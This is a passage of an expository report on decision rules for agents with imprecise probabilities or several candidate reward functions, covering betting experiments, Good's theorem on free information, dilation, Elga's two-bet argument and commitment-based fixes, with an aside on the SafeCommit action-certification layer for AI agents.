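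The other two leaders used a set of probabilities in a rather limited sense. For an interval from L to U, a player that weights the worst expected payoff by γ and the best by 1 − γ prefers heads to tails when

L + U > 2δ

The weight γ cancels out, so these players bet on heads whenever the midpoint of the interval was above the price. They never had reason to abstain, because they gave the worst case no more than half the weight. An agent that used the midpoint as its single probability would have made the same bets.

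Levi's full rule wasn't tested in this game, but it would have behaved like Γ-maximin, because abstaining is E-admissible and has the best worst case whenever the price is inside the interval. Bewley's rule, with abstaining as the default, gives the same result. Γ-maximin's poor performance in this game therefore counts against all three rules.

*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) repeats the game with players that start with a convex set of priors and update each one on the evidence. Across the set, the chance of heads initially ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. In the paper's worked example, 24 of the first 25 tosses land heads, which narrows the range only to 0.2–0.984. The price is 0.55. The table gives each rule's score for each action. The row for Stan was added for this report.

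| Player | Heads | Tails | Abstain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin (lowest expected payoff) | −0.35 | −0.434 | 0 | Abstain |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 0.7 | 0.868 | 0.434 | Abstain |
| Optimist (three quarters best case, one quarter worst) | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0 | Heads |
| Maximum entropy (the chance nearest to one half) | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | Tails |
| Stan | 0.376 | −0.376 | 0 | Heads |

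The maximum entropy player bets on tails after seeing 24 heads in 25 tosses, because its range of probabilities still includes one half. Over the full tests, Γ-maximin abstained in about 77 games out of 1,000, minimax regret in about 25, and Stan and the optimist in none. Among the imprecise players, the optimist had the highest average payoffs and Γ-maximin the lowest. Using Dempster–Shafer theory, another way to represent and combine evidence, narrowed the ranges slightly faster but did not detectably change the payoffs.

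In *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024), Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis describe the underlying problem, which is that the tools that let an agent represent ignorance also make it decide worse. Peden and colleagues, in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, tried to solve this with a method called Alpha Cut, which discards distributions that gave the observed evidence too low a probability, but they concluded that it did not solve the problem.

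The size of the problem depends heavily on the priors, though. The optimist in the 2024 game learns slowly because it bets like a standard Bayesian who has already seen 49 heads and 49 tails. A set of lighter priors can start with the same range of 0.01 to 0.99 and, after the same 25 tosses, narrow it to about 0.92–0.96. Every player in the table would then bet on heads. This set was not part of the 2024 comparison, and its priors have the drawback that they put most of their probability on coins that almost always land the same way. The tests show that slow learning hurts an agent's results, but an agent with a set of distributions doesn't have to learn that slowly.

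### Whether the losing players were cautious

A defender of Γ-maximin might accept lower average payoffs to avoid losses. The 2024 experiment included a "Caution Check" that counted how often each player's total winnings were below zero. Stan had the fewest such losses. Minimax regret and a pessimistic version of the weighted-average player had nearly as few, and the optimist had slightly more. Γ-maximin had more losses than all of these, and the interval dominance player had by far the most.

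Players using Γ-maximin, the rule designed to guard against bad cases, were in debt more often than players using the rule that ignores them. This is probably because a player that abstains early builds up no winnings to absorb later losses. Γ-maximin did maximise the lowest expected payoff in each separate game, as designed, but that is a different aim from rarely being in debt over a long series.

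Radzvilas and colleagues had already questioned the word "cautious" for this reason in the 2023 paper. It might mean performing well in the hardest conditions, as the maximum entropy player did when the coin was fair. It might mean limiting the worst expected loss, as Γ-maximin does. Or it might mean avoiding the risk of choosing an inferior decision rule, as the leading players did.

The researchers also note limits to their results. The coin had a fixed bias that players could learn, players always got zero for abstaining, and many of the rules were originally meant for situations where learning is impossible. Those limits matter even more for reward functions. Players learn something about the coin from every toss, while the online shop can process a thousand refunds without learning what its policy is worth. The experiments are relevant to an agent unsure of its reward function only if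 it receives feedback about what it should value. Without that feedback, nobody can score the players against a true answer as the researchers did.

### Acting only with a certificate

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes combining a unanimity test with an attempt to learn more. It considers AI agents that rely on stored memories when they delete files, send messages or take other actions with lasting effects. A memory may be relevant but out of date. For example, an agent may remember that a folder holds temporary files, although someone has since started using it for shared results.

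SafeCommit sits between the agent's reasoning and its actions. It lists possible states of the world that would affect whether an action is safe, scores how badly each fits the evidence, and discards those that score above a threshold. It certifies only actions that are safe in every remaining state. If several actions qualify, it can choose the one with the highest task reward after a penalty for severe side effects. If none does, it looks for a low-effort check that could rule out the states that prevent certification, such as finding out who owns the folder. When no check is worth making, it defers, asks for approval or abstains.

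The threshold is set using past cases in which the true world is known, so that the true world survives with probability at least 1 − α. An action that is safe in all the surviving worlds can then be unsafe only if the true world was discarded, which happens with probability at most α. This guarantee covers a single decision, and an agent that makes many decisions needs a separate argument.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the system in a simulator with α at 5%.

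| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Make one random check, then act on the best guess | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Without checks, the system shows the same paralysis as Bewley's rule and declines to act in more than half of the cases. An average of 0.55 checks per case removes the paralysis with almost no increase in unsafe actions. But the simulator makes this easy, because each case has only three to six possible worlds, the checks always give correct answers, and the researchers specified in advance which actions were safe. They present the results as a test of the mechanism, not as evidence about deployed agents.

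The uncertainty in SafeCommit is about facts, but the test could use reward functions instead. The functions would not need a common scale, because the test would only check whether an action meets each function's cut-off, though someone would have to choose those cut-offs. In the running example, if an action had to be worth at least 0.3 at every permitted w, the test would certify h when h is worth 0.4 or 0.6. When h is worth 0.2, the test would certify nothing, and the agent would need to ask someone or fall back on its default.

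Requiring unanimity protects the agent only against possibilities in the set. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true world off the initial list in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, twice the target. The system never fell back in these cases, because the same wrong action could be chosen under every remaining world. An agent could make the same mistake if its reward set omits something that matters, since a wrong action could then score well on every function in the set.

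## Free information and planning ahead

The checks that SafeCommit made before acting removed its paralysis, but an agent that uses a set of reward functions may prefer not to receive free information, and under some rules it will give up reward to avoid it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of an agent with one probability distribution and one reward function, since such an agent can always disregard what it learns.

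### Good's theorem

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the theorem with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white ones. A fair coin selects the urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. An agent that doesn't know which urn the coin selected takes the bet, which has an expected value of 1. An agent that finds out first takes the bet only if the urn is the black one, so its expected value before finding out is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

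For the general proof, write P(k) for the probability of learning result k, and V(x, k) for the expected value of option x given that result. The two expected values are

choosing after learning: Σ P(k) × (highest V(x, k) for any x)

choosing now: the highest Σ P(k) × V(x, k) for any x

The expected value of choosing after seeing free information can't be smaller than the expected value of choosing now, because the option that is best now will still be available after every result. It is larger if some result would lead the agent to a better option. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey anticipated this argument in an unpublished note, and finds another early version in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

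The theorem assumes the agent knows in advance that it will update its probabilities by conditioning on what it learns and then maximise expected value. "Free" means that learning changes neither the options nor the value of their outcomes. Learning who the murderer is before reading a detective novel isn't free, because it makes the novel less enjoyable to read.

An agent that expects to draw the wrong conclusions from evidence can have a good reason not to look at it. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye describes a clock whose single hand points to 1, 2, 3 or 4, where a glance rules out only the opposite position. One bet wins 0.4 if the number is even and loses 0.6 if it is odd, and another wins 0.4 if it is odd and loses 0.6 if it is even. If the hand is at 1, an agent that looks learns only that it is at 1, 2 or 4. It then thinks an even number is twice as likely as an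 odd one, takes the even bet and loses. It makes the corresponding mistake at every other position. Without looking, it would turn down both bets and lose nothing. Looking leads to a loss because the agent can't tell exactly what its evidence is. If it could, it would work out that the hand is at 1, since only that position leaves 1, 2 and 4 open.

Good's theorem also applies to an agent that is unsure of its reward function, provided it has a single probability distribution over the candidates and a common scale for comparing them. The agent can then treat the correct reward function as one more unknown fact.

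### Seidenfeld's coin

*A contrast between two decision rules* (Seidenfeld, 2004) shows how the theorem fails for Γ-maximin. Its example uses equivalents of options f and g, which are worth w and 1 − w, where w can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. In the paper, w is the probability of an event, but the arithmetic is the same if w is the weight on reward function R1. A ticket gives the agent f if a fair coin lands heads and g if it lands tails, so before the toss the ticket is worth 0.5 whatever the value of w.

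The agent can buy the ticket for 0.40 without seeing the coin, for a net value of 0.10. Or it can look at the coin first, and then either buy the ticket for only 0.35 or take a payment of 0.05 instead. (One sentence in the paper gives the payment as 0.5, but the other figures require 0.05.)

After heads, the ticket is worth w, which can be as low as 0.25. Buying it for 0.35 could therefore lose 0.10, so an agent using Γ-maximin takes the 0.05 instead. After tails, the ticket is worth 1 − w, and the agent again takes the 0.05. If it foresees this, it assigns a value of 0.05 to looking and a net value of 0.10 to buying without looking, so it prefers to buy without looking. It turns down information that comes with a discount, and it would pay up to another 0.05 to avoid seeing the coin.

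The agent could do better by following a plan. The table gives the net value of each plan before the toss.

| Plan | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy without looking | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Look, then buy either way | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Look, then take the payment either way | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Look, then buy only after heads | −0.025 | 0.10 | 0.225 | −0.025 |
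| Look, then buy only after tails | 0.225 | 0.10 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

An agent that decides in **normal form** chooses one of these plans at the start and carries it out. Under Γ-maximin, it looks and then buys regardless of what it sees. An agent that decides in **extensive form** chooses again at each decision point, using the beliefs and values it has then.

Decision theorists call an agent "resolute" if it sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, and "sophisticated" if it predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed. In Seidenfeld's example, a resolute agent using Γ-maximin gets 0.15 and a sophisticated one gets 0.10. A naive agent, which plans as if it will follow through but then doesn't, looks at the coin intending to buy and ends up with 0.05.

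Bradley and Steele compare the sophisticated agent to Odysseus, who would most like to hear the sirens untied and stay on board. He knows that if he were untied he would jump into the sea, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Similarly, if Seidenfeld's agent could sign a binding order to buy the ticket at 0.35 whatever the coin showed, it would sign and then look at the coin. A resolute agent would look and then buy the ticket without needing a binding order.

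### Dilation

Whichever way the coin lands, seeing it widens the ticket's range of values from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Seidenfeld and Wasserman examined this effect, called **dilation**, in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). It occurs when every possible result of an observation gives an event a lower minimum probability and a higher maximum probability than it had before. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe it as a uniform loss of precision.

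The coin toss gives the agent no information about w. It matters because the better result differs across the reward functions in the set. Heads is better than tails at w = 0.75 but worse at w = 0.25. Before the toss, these effects cancel at every w, so the ticket works as a hedge. After the toss, the agent evaluates f or g alone.

Seidenfeld (2012), in *Extending Bayesian Theory to Cooperative Groups*, gives a more extreme case. He takes a fair coin and an event that could have almost any probability, and defines a second event that occurs if the coin lands heads and the first event happens, or if the coin lands tails and the first event doesn't happen. The second event's probability is exactly one half before the toss, but could be anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1 afterwards. He advises researchers to design experiments that avoid dilation.

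With reward functions, the coin doesn't change the set, but the ticket's value spreads out in the same way. This requires the reward functions to share a scale. If the agent multiplied every value under R2 by 3, the ticket would no longer be worth the same at every w. The price and the payment must also count equally under both reward functions.

Dilation doesn't force an agent to refuse information. The next table applies other rules to Seidenfeld's example, assuming the agent predicts its own later choices. Only the Γ-maximin row comes from his paper.

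| Rule | After seeing the coin | Value of looking | Looks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Takes the payment | 0.05 | No |
| Levi: best worst case among E-admissible options | Takes the payment | 0.05 | No |
| Minimax regret | Buys | 0.15 | Yes |
| Equal-weight averaging | Buys | 0.15 | Yes |
| Keep the default, when the later default is the payment | Takes the payment | 0.05 | No |
| Keep the default, when the later default is buying | Buys | 0.15 | Yes |

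After heads, buying is best when w is above 0.4 and the payment is best when w is below 0.4, so both are E-admissible. Levi's security test then selects the payment. Bradley and Steele list Levi among those who think agents should predict their later choices, and an agent that does this and follows Levi's full rule won't look. Under the rule that keeps the default, the decision depends on what the agent will count as the default after looking, and it may not have settled that yet.

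### Does E-admissibility favour looking?

Seidenfeld holds that E-admissibility, unlike Γ-maximin, favours looking. At any w, an agent that looks and then makes the best choice for that w can expect at least 0.15, compared with 0.10 for buying without looking. When w is between 0.4 and 0.6, the best choice is to buy whatever the result, which has a value of 0.15. Outside that range, the best choice is to buy after only one of the results, and the value rises to 0.225 at either end.

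This argument assumes that one member of the set will determine the later choice, but E-admissibility doesn't ensure that. After either result, it permits the agent to buy or to take the payment, so the agent could follow any of the four plans that begin with looking. When w is 0.25, the plan of buying only after heads is worth −0.025, and the purchase is worth −0.10 once the coin has landed heads. If the agent expects to choose between buying and the payment by tossing a second fair coin, looking would be worth 0.10 to it for every w, the same as buying without looking.

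Bradley and Steele make this objection to Seidenfeld by comparing the set to a committee. In their main example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects the urn to draw from, and the bet again wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white. Every committee member initially gives black a probability of one half, so the bet is worth 1. Once the members learn which urn was selected, their probabilities for black may range from 0 to 1, and their values for the bet from −1 to 3.

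Suppose one member, Mrs. Black, is certain that all the black marbles are in urn X. If she were in charge, she would want to know which urn the coin selected, then bet on X and decline to bet on Y, for an expected value of 1.5. But if the committee follows maximality, it may either bet or decline after either result. So to her, learning could be worth 1.5, 1, 0 or −0.5, depending on what the committee does. Paying a small fee to choose without learning is worth slightly less than 1, which falls inside that range. She can't rank either option above the other, so maximality permits both.

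This objection seems right if the later choice is arbitrary, but an agent can use its plan to decide between options its rule leaves open. In Seidenfeld's example, buying is E-admissible after heads and after tails, so the agent can look and then buy either way without choosing an option its rule forbids. An agent using Γ-maximin can't do this, because its rule requires it to take the payment. E-admissibility therefore favours looking if the agent remembers its plan and uses it to break ties, but not if it picks arbitrarily.

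### Rules that permit ignorance and rules that require it

Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires an agent to avoid free information. By Good's theorem, learning is at least as good as not learning under any one member of the set, provided the agent later chooses the options that are best under that member. Those options are all maximal at the later stage, so the agent might choose them. For each member, learning might therefore turn out at least as well as not learning. They also show that E-admissibility never requires an agent to avoid free information.

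They therefore weaken the requirement that a rational agent never pay to avoid free information. In their version, a good decision rule may permit such payments but must never require them. Maximality and E-admissibility meet this requirement, but Γ-maximin does not. In the urn example, an agent using Γ-maximin foresees that it will decline the bet and get 0 if it learns the information, so it will pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning it.

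A rule that permits an agent to pay to stay ignorant, without requiring it, is less reassuring than it seems, because the agent still has to choose between paying and learning. If it chooses by Levi's security test, it will decline the bet after learning either result, because the bet could be worth −1. Foreseeing this, it will pay to avoid learning, just as the agent that uses Γ-maximin does. This application of Levi's test is an addition to the original example, but it shows that a tie-breaker meant to make choices safer can require an agent to stay ignorant when the rule alone only permits it.

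Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, approaches the problem through beliefs. Before seeing new evidence, an agent that will update a suitable set of probabilities on it defers to the updated set, in a technical sense called S-Trust. Molinari treats this as one way such an agent values evidence. This doesn't remove the problem for decisions, because an agent using Γ-maximin can trust its later probabilities completely and still dislike what its later self will do with them.

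### Why Γ-maximin turns information down

Γ-maximin agents refuse information because the rule violates the independence axiom. In the earlier coin flip between receiving g and choosing between f and h, the agent plans to take f but switches to h once the flip has ruled out g. If h is worth 0.4, the switch lowers the value the agent can guarantee before the flip from 0.5 to 0.325. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch, so it would give up as much as 0.175 in value to choose before seeing the coin.

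Bradley and Steele use the same kind of reversal to argue that no rule can do better than maximality here. Someone who accepts sets of probabilities must either leave some options unranked or violate independence. An agent violates independence if, for example, it prefers A to B but reverses that preference when a coin may replace either option with C. Such an agent will pay to commit itself to B before the coin lands. An agent that leaves some options unranked instead may avoid information but never has to.

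An agent doesn't need a set of probabilities to behave this way. Ye gives an example, based on Lara Buchak's theory of risk-averse choice, in which three states have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. One lottery pays 2, 1 and 0 in those states, and another pays −1, 4 and 0. The agent discounts good results by squaring the probability of doing at least that well, which makes the first lottery worth about 0.28 and the second about 0.14.

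If the agent learns that it isn't in the third state, the second lottery becomes better than the first, at 1.22 to 1.11. In the third state both lotteries pay 0, so the choice doesn't matter. Looking first therefore leads to the same payoffs as the second lottery. The agent currently values that lottery less than the first, so it prefers not to look.

### Sticking to the plan

Ye accepts that Good's principle can fail for these agents but defends a different one, that more evidence is always at least as good as less if the agent is certain to follow whichever available plan looks best beforehand. Without a forecast, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has two plans, to take it or leave it. A forecast adds two more, to do whatever suits the forecast or to do the opposite. Evidence adds plans without removing any, so the best plan can't get worse. This also holds for an agent using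 Γ-maximin, because the agent compares the plans before the evidence arrives.

It is hard to explain why the agent should follow the plan once the coin has landed. After heads, buying could be worth −0.10, and under its own rule it would take 0.05 instead. One possible answer is to ignore the coin. In *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2004) argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, and that this avoids dilation. An agent that looked at Seidenfeld's coin and then ignored it would still value the ticket at 0.5 and would buy it. In this case, ignoring the coin and sticking to the plan lead to the same choices.

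Ignoring the coin is harder to defend when the set contains reward functions. After heads, the agent knows it is about to give up 0.35 for f, which is worth nothing under R2. It would have to value f as if it might still be g. A better defence of the plan is that the coin toss treated the two reward functions evenly. When two people draw lots for something they both want, the loser's wish for it isn't a reason to draw again. This defence helps if R1 and R2 represent competing claims that both deserve weight. It is less convincing if only one of them is right, because the agent may then be giving up 0.35 for something worthless.

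### Learning what to value

An agent can also receive information about its reward function. If the information only removes functions from the set, an agent using Γ-maximin never has a reason to refuse it. An option's lowest value over part of the set is at least as high as its lowest value over the whole set, so the agent can guarantee at least as much as before. In the running example, with h worth 0.4, the agent can at first guarantee 0.4. If it learned whether w was above or below 0.5, it could take f or g accordingly and guarantee 0.5.

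Disagreement within a set can even encourage an agent to learn. Seidenfeld describes a clinical trial, reported by Kadane in 1996, that compared two drugs for controlling blood pressure during open-heart surgery. The researchers recorded the opinions of five experts and updated them as results came in. If all five favoured one drug for a new patient, the patient received it. If they disagreed, E-admissibility permitted both drugs, which let the researchers choose whichever would make the result more informative.

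Information about values can also cause dilation if the agent doesn't know how reliable the information is. In an invented example, the agent thinks R1 and R2 are equally likely to be right, so w is exactly 0.5, and h is worth 0.4. An adviser will name one of the two functions, but the chance that the adviser is correct could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, whichever function is right. Without asking the adviser, the agent takes f or g, each with an expected value of 0.5.

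If the adviser names R1, the probability that R1 is right could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Options f and g could then each be worth as little as 0.25, so an agent using Γ-maximin takes h. It does the same if the adviser names R2. Asking is therefore worth only 0.4, and a sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.1 in value to avoid hearing the answer. It then takes an option that is worth nothing if the other reward function is right, whereas hearing the answer would have led it to take h, the hedge.

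## Series of permitted choices that end badly

An agent can also end up worse off through a series of choices in which it learns nothing. In an invented example, an agent holds A, which is worth 10 under R1 and 0 under R2. A trader offers to swap A for B, which is worth 0 under R1 and 10 under R2, and then to swap B for A−, which is worth 9 under R1 and −1 under R2. The reward set contains every mixture of R1 and R2 in which the weight w on R1 is from 0.25 to 0.75.

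| Option | Under R1 | Under R2 | Value at w = 0.25 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| A− | 9 | −1 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

B is better than A when w is below 0.5, and A− is better than B when w is above 0.55. E-admissibility and maximality therefore permit both swaps, but an agent that makes both swaps ends up with A−, which is worth 1 less than A at every w. If the trader had offered all three options together, both rules would have rejected A−. Interval dominance would still have permitted it, since A− can be worth 6.5 and no option guarantees more than 2.5. A− is worse than A under both R1 and R2, so the loss doesn't depend on mixtures or on a common scale.

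Some rules avoid this loss. Γ-maximin and Levi's security test rule out the second swap, which would lower the worst case from 2.5 to 1.5. Bewley's rule, which permits leaving the default only if every reward function favors the change, rules out the first. But suppose the second offer is A+, worth 11 under R1 and 1 under R2, and the agent can get it only by taking B first. An agent that applies Bewley's rule to one offer at a time refuses B and never reaches A+, which is better than A under both functions. Looking ahead doesn't help if whatever the agent holds becomes its default, because once it had B it would refuse A+ too.

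### Elga's two bets

Elga's case against imprecise probabilities uses a pair of bets on a proposition H, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Someone offers the agent one bet and, right after it decides, the other. The agent knows the arrangement in advance, its opinion about H doesn't change, and it values money linearly. It assigns H an imprecise probability of 10% to 80%.

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Range of expected value |
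|---|---|---|---|
| First bet only | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Second bet only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Considered alone, the first bet is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%. A rule that permits any choice that is best according to at least one member of the set will treat each bet as optional. But an agent that refuses both gets nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed it $5. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will take at least one of the bets, though not necessarily both, since an agent confident about H may prefer one alone. He supports this premise only by asking readers to imagine an agent that turns down both.

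Elga argues that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can leave each bet optional on its own and also forbid the agent to refuse both. Permissive rules such as Levi's allow the agent to refuse both. Strict rules, such as valuing every bet at the midpoint of the range, forbid this but bring back the false precision that a set of probabilities is supposed to avoid. The midpoint of this range is 45%, so a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would have to be worth exactly $45. A third kind of rule makes the second choice depend on the first, and Elga rejects each version he considers.

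Levi had already accepted that an agent might refuse both bets. According to Elga, Levi thought the agent had no obligation to use the same probability distribution in both decisions, and that requiring this would make judgements of probability too rigid over time.

The same bets can be stated for reward functions if we read "H is true" as R1 and "H is false" as R2, provided that the rewards from the two bets can be added together. Taking both bets is then better than taking neither under each function, so we don't need to put the functions on a common scale. If Elga's argument works, it seems to show that a rational agent has only one reward function.

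### Looking ahead

The agent knows the second bet is coming, so it can predict whether it will take it. Suppose it uses Γ-maximin. If it has taken the first bet, it will take the second, because together they guarantee 5 and the first alone could have an expected value of −5. If it has refused the first bet, it will refuse the second, which alone could have an expected value of −7.5. Taking the first bet therefore leads to a sure 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so the agent takes both. Levi's full rule gives the same result when the agent uses the security test to predict its later choice.

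Elga originally listed Γ-maximin among the rules that can permit refusing both. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out the mistake, and Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument doesn't apply to the rule, though it still has the problem with free information.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also criticises Elga for valuing each bet as though the other didn't exist. The value of the first bet depends on what the agent will do about the second. Elga can't simply appeal to the principle that rational agents reject dominated options, either. Taking both bets dominates taking neither, but the agent never chooses between those two at a single moment.

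Chandler proves that an agent using Γ-maximin takes at least one of the two bets, whatever its range of probabilities for H. The proof assumes that the agent is sure it will remember its first choice, keep the same opinion about H and choose rationally later. Under the same assumptions, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can permit it to refuse both.

This is the main weakness of looking ahead as a repair, since a rule that leaves the second choice open gives the agent nothing definite to predict. Suppose its set includes certainty that H is true, and it expects to settle the second bet by tossing a coin. By the lights of that member, refusing the first bet is worth 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = 7.5, and taking it is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2.5. E-admissibility therefore permits the agent to refuse the first bet. If another member is certain that H is false, the rule then permits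 it to refuse the second. (Chandler's printed figures are for certainty that H is false, which favours taking the first bet, but the conclusion stands.)

Looking ahead also requires knowing that the second bet is coming. If it comes as a surprise, an agent using Γ-maximin refuses both bets. The first refusal protects it in case H is likely, and the second protects it in case H is unlikely. H can't be both, so the agent could never need both protections, and by taking the safer option each time it has given up a sure $5.

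### Committing to a plan

An agent could instead let its first choice constrain its second. In one version that Elga considers, the first choice changes the agent's beliefs. When the agent refuses the first bet, its probability range for H narrows from 10–80% to 60–80%, so it takes the second bet. Elga objects that the agent has learned nothing about H. By the same reasoning, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

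Narrowing is less strange for some reward functions than it is for beliefs about the weather. A person torn between two careers may come to care more about the one they choose, and this needn't be a mistake. But if the agent is acting for someone else, its choice is no more evidence about what that person wants than the choice about the poncho is evidence about the rain. If the agent narrowed its reward set to fit its choice, it would become more certain of the person's values just because it had acted on a guess about them.

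Another version doesn't change the agent's beliefs but has an agent that refuses the first bet plan to take the second. Elga replies by comparing two situations for Sally, who cares only about money. In one, she refuses the first bet and is then offered the second. In the other, she is only ever offered the second. Her beliefs and the financial results of taking or refusing the second bet are the same in both, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require more of her in one situation than in the other. If breaking a plan doesn't bother her, he sees no more reason for a rule against breaking plans than for a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to the view that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not.

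Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, describes commitment less arbitrarily, as cooperation between the agent's successive selves. His proposed methods prevent money pumps, which are series of trades that lead to a sure loss, and other dominated strategies. However, the agent can no longer use ordinary dynamic programming, which solves each later part of a problem without regard to the rest.

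The debate reopened in 2026, when an EA Forum post endorsed Elga's conclusion and used it to dismiss the argument from unawareness, which Thornley has also challenged. Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that even agents with a single probability sometimes need commitments. In a well-known case from Derek Parfit, a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if the hitchhiker will pay on reaching town, when paying no longer benefits the hitchhiker. If commitment is reasonable there, it is hard to see why Sally can't use it too. But this reply helps only people who accept commitment in Parfit's case, and many people don't.

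Reward functions allow a better reply, at least if R1 and R2 represent the interests of two people. The first bet takes 10 from one person to give the other 15. An agent that has taken it has a reason to take the second bet, which more than repays the person who lost. The agent would not have that reason if it were offered only the second bet. Elga could answer that the reward functions should then include fairness, so the two situations do differ in something the agent cares about. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that such an agent may need to look at its history before it chooses.

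### When consistency rules out a hedge

Several philosophers have proposed rules for imprecise probabilities that forbid refusing both of Elga's bets. On Sarah Moss's account, an agent identifies with one probability function in its set at a time and rarely switches. On Rohan Sud's, the agent avoids any choice that belongs to a series that no function in the set ranks first. Susanna Rinard holds that it can be indeterminate whether the agent may refuse a particular bet, but that the agent definitely may not refuse both.

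Seamus Bradley (2019) argues in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* that all three also forbid something reasonable. He uses a version of Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. The agent first chooses between bets on red and blue. It then chooses between bets on "not blue" and "not red" for a second draw, made after the first marble is put back. Each winning bet pays 1. Many people choose red and then "not red" because those bets have known chances. The table gives the total expected value of each series (these totals are not in Bradley's paper).

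| Bets chosen | No blue marbles | One third blue | Two thirds blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then "not red" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red, then "not blue" | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Blue, then "not red" | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Blue, then "not blue" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing red and then "not red" is a hedge that ranks first at only one proportion, where all four series tie. Bradley thinks a tie isn't enough to justify a real preference for known chances, and that such a preference should survive if the bet on blue pays slightly more. With that change, no member of the set ranks the hedge first, and the three rules forbid it. He concludes that the feature that lets these rules avoid Elga's problem also prevents them from accounting for caution about unknown chances.

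The table suggests a reply to Bradley. If blue pays slightly more, then betting on blue and then on "not blue" has a total expected value above 1 whenever the urn contains any blue marbles, and exactly 1 when it contains none. An agent that insists on red and "not red" never does better than this and usually does worse. As with Elga's bets, the agent is guarding against two things that can't both be true, since it avoids blue in case there are few blue marbles and avoids "not blue" in case there are many. Bradley allows that defenders of the three rules might treat bets on separate draws differently from bets on a single event, but they can give a simpler answer by using the expected values.

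However, a series of cautious choices isn't always wasteful. If nothing pays extra, both hedges guarantee 1, but a rule that ignores ties and permits only series that come first would forbid both. Applying maximality to whole series permits a hedge that no other series beats, and still forbids the agent to refuse both of Elga's bets.

### Remembering what it passed up

The remaining fix leaves unranked options unranked but requires the agent to refuse anything worse than an option it has already passed up. In the trading example, an agent that has swapped A for B must then refuse A−, which it can do without thinking that B is better. Bradley makes a related point in *Pick the sugar*. He argues that someone who can't compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari can still choose rationally over time, because the link between preference and rational permission is looser than people usually assume.

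Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this fix into a formal rule. It is closer to the case of a set of reward functions than most of this literature because it assumes precise beliefs and allows only preferences to be incomplete.

Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The rule rejects any option that the agent considers worse than another, and then any option that the agent considers exactly as good as a rejected one. Petersen's version for series of choices is Dynamic Strong Maximality, which applies to plans. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable now. It may then pick any of these that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point.

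Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss. An agent is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it. Opportunism is the stronger condition, and Petersen proves that agents following the dynamic rule satisfy it. The proofs require only that the agent's preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference, not that they be transitive.

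An agent that knows what each choice leads to can re-plan at every step and never end up with an outcome worse than another it could have reached. The same is true when chance events intervene, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that predicts its own later choices can avoid such outcomes without that condition. But looking ahead isn't enough if the agent uses ordinary Strong Maximality, because backward reasoning compares only the options at each point.

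An agent that uses Petersen's rule and knows both of the trader's offers can keep A, or swap it for B and stop there. In the version with A+, it may end up with A+ or B but not with A. It therefore avoids the sure loss and doesn't miss the sure gain. In Elga's case, an agent that has refused the first bet must take the second.

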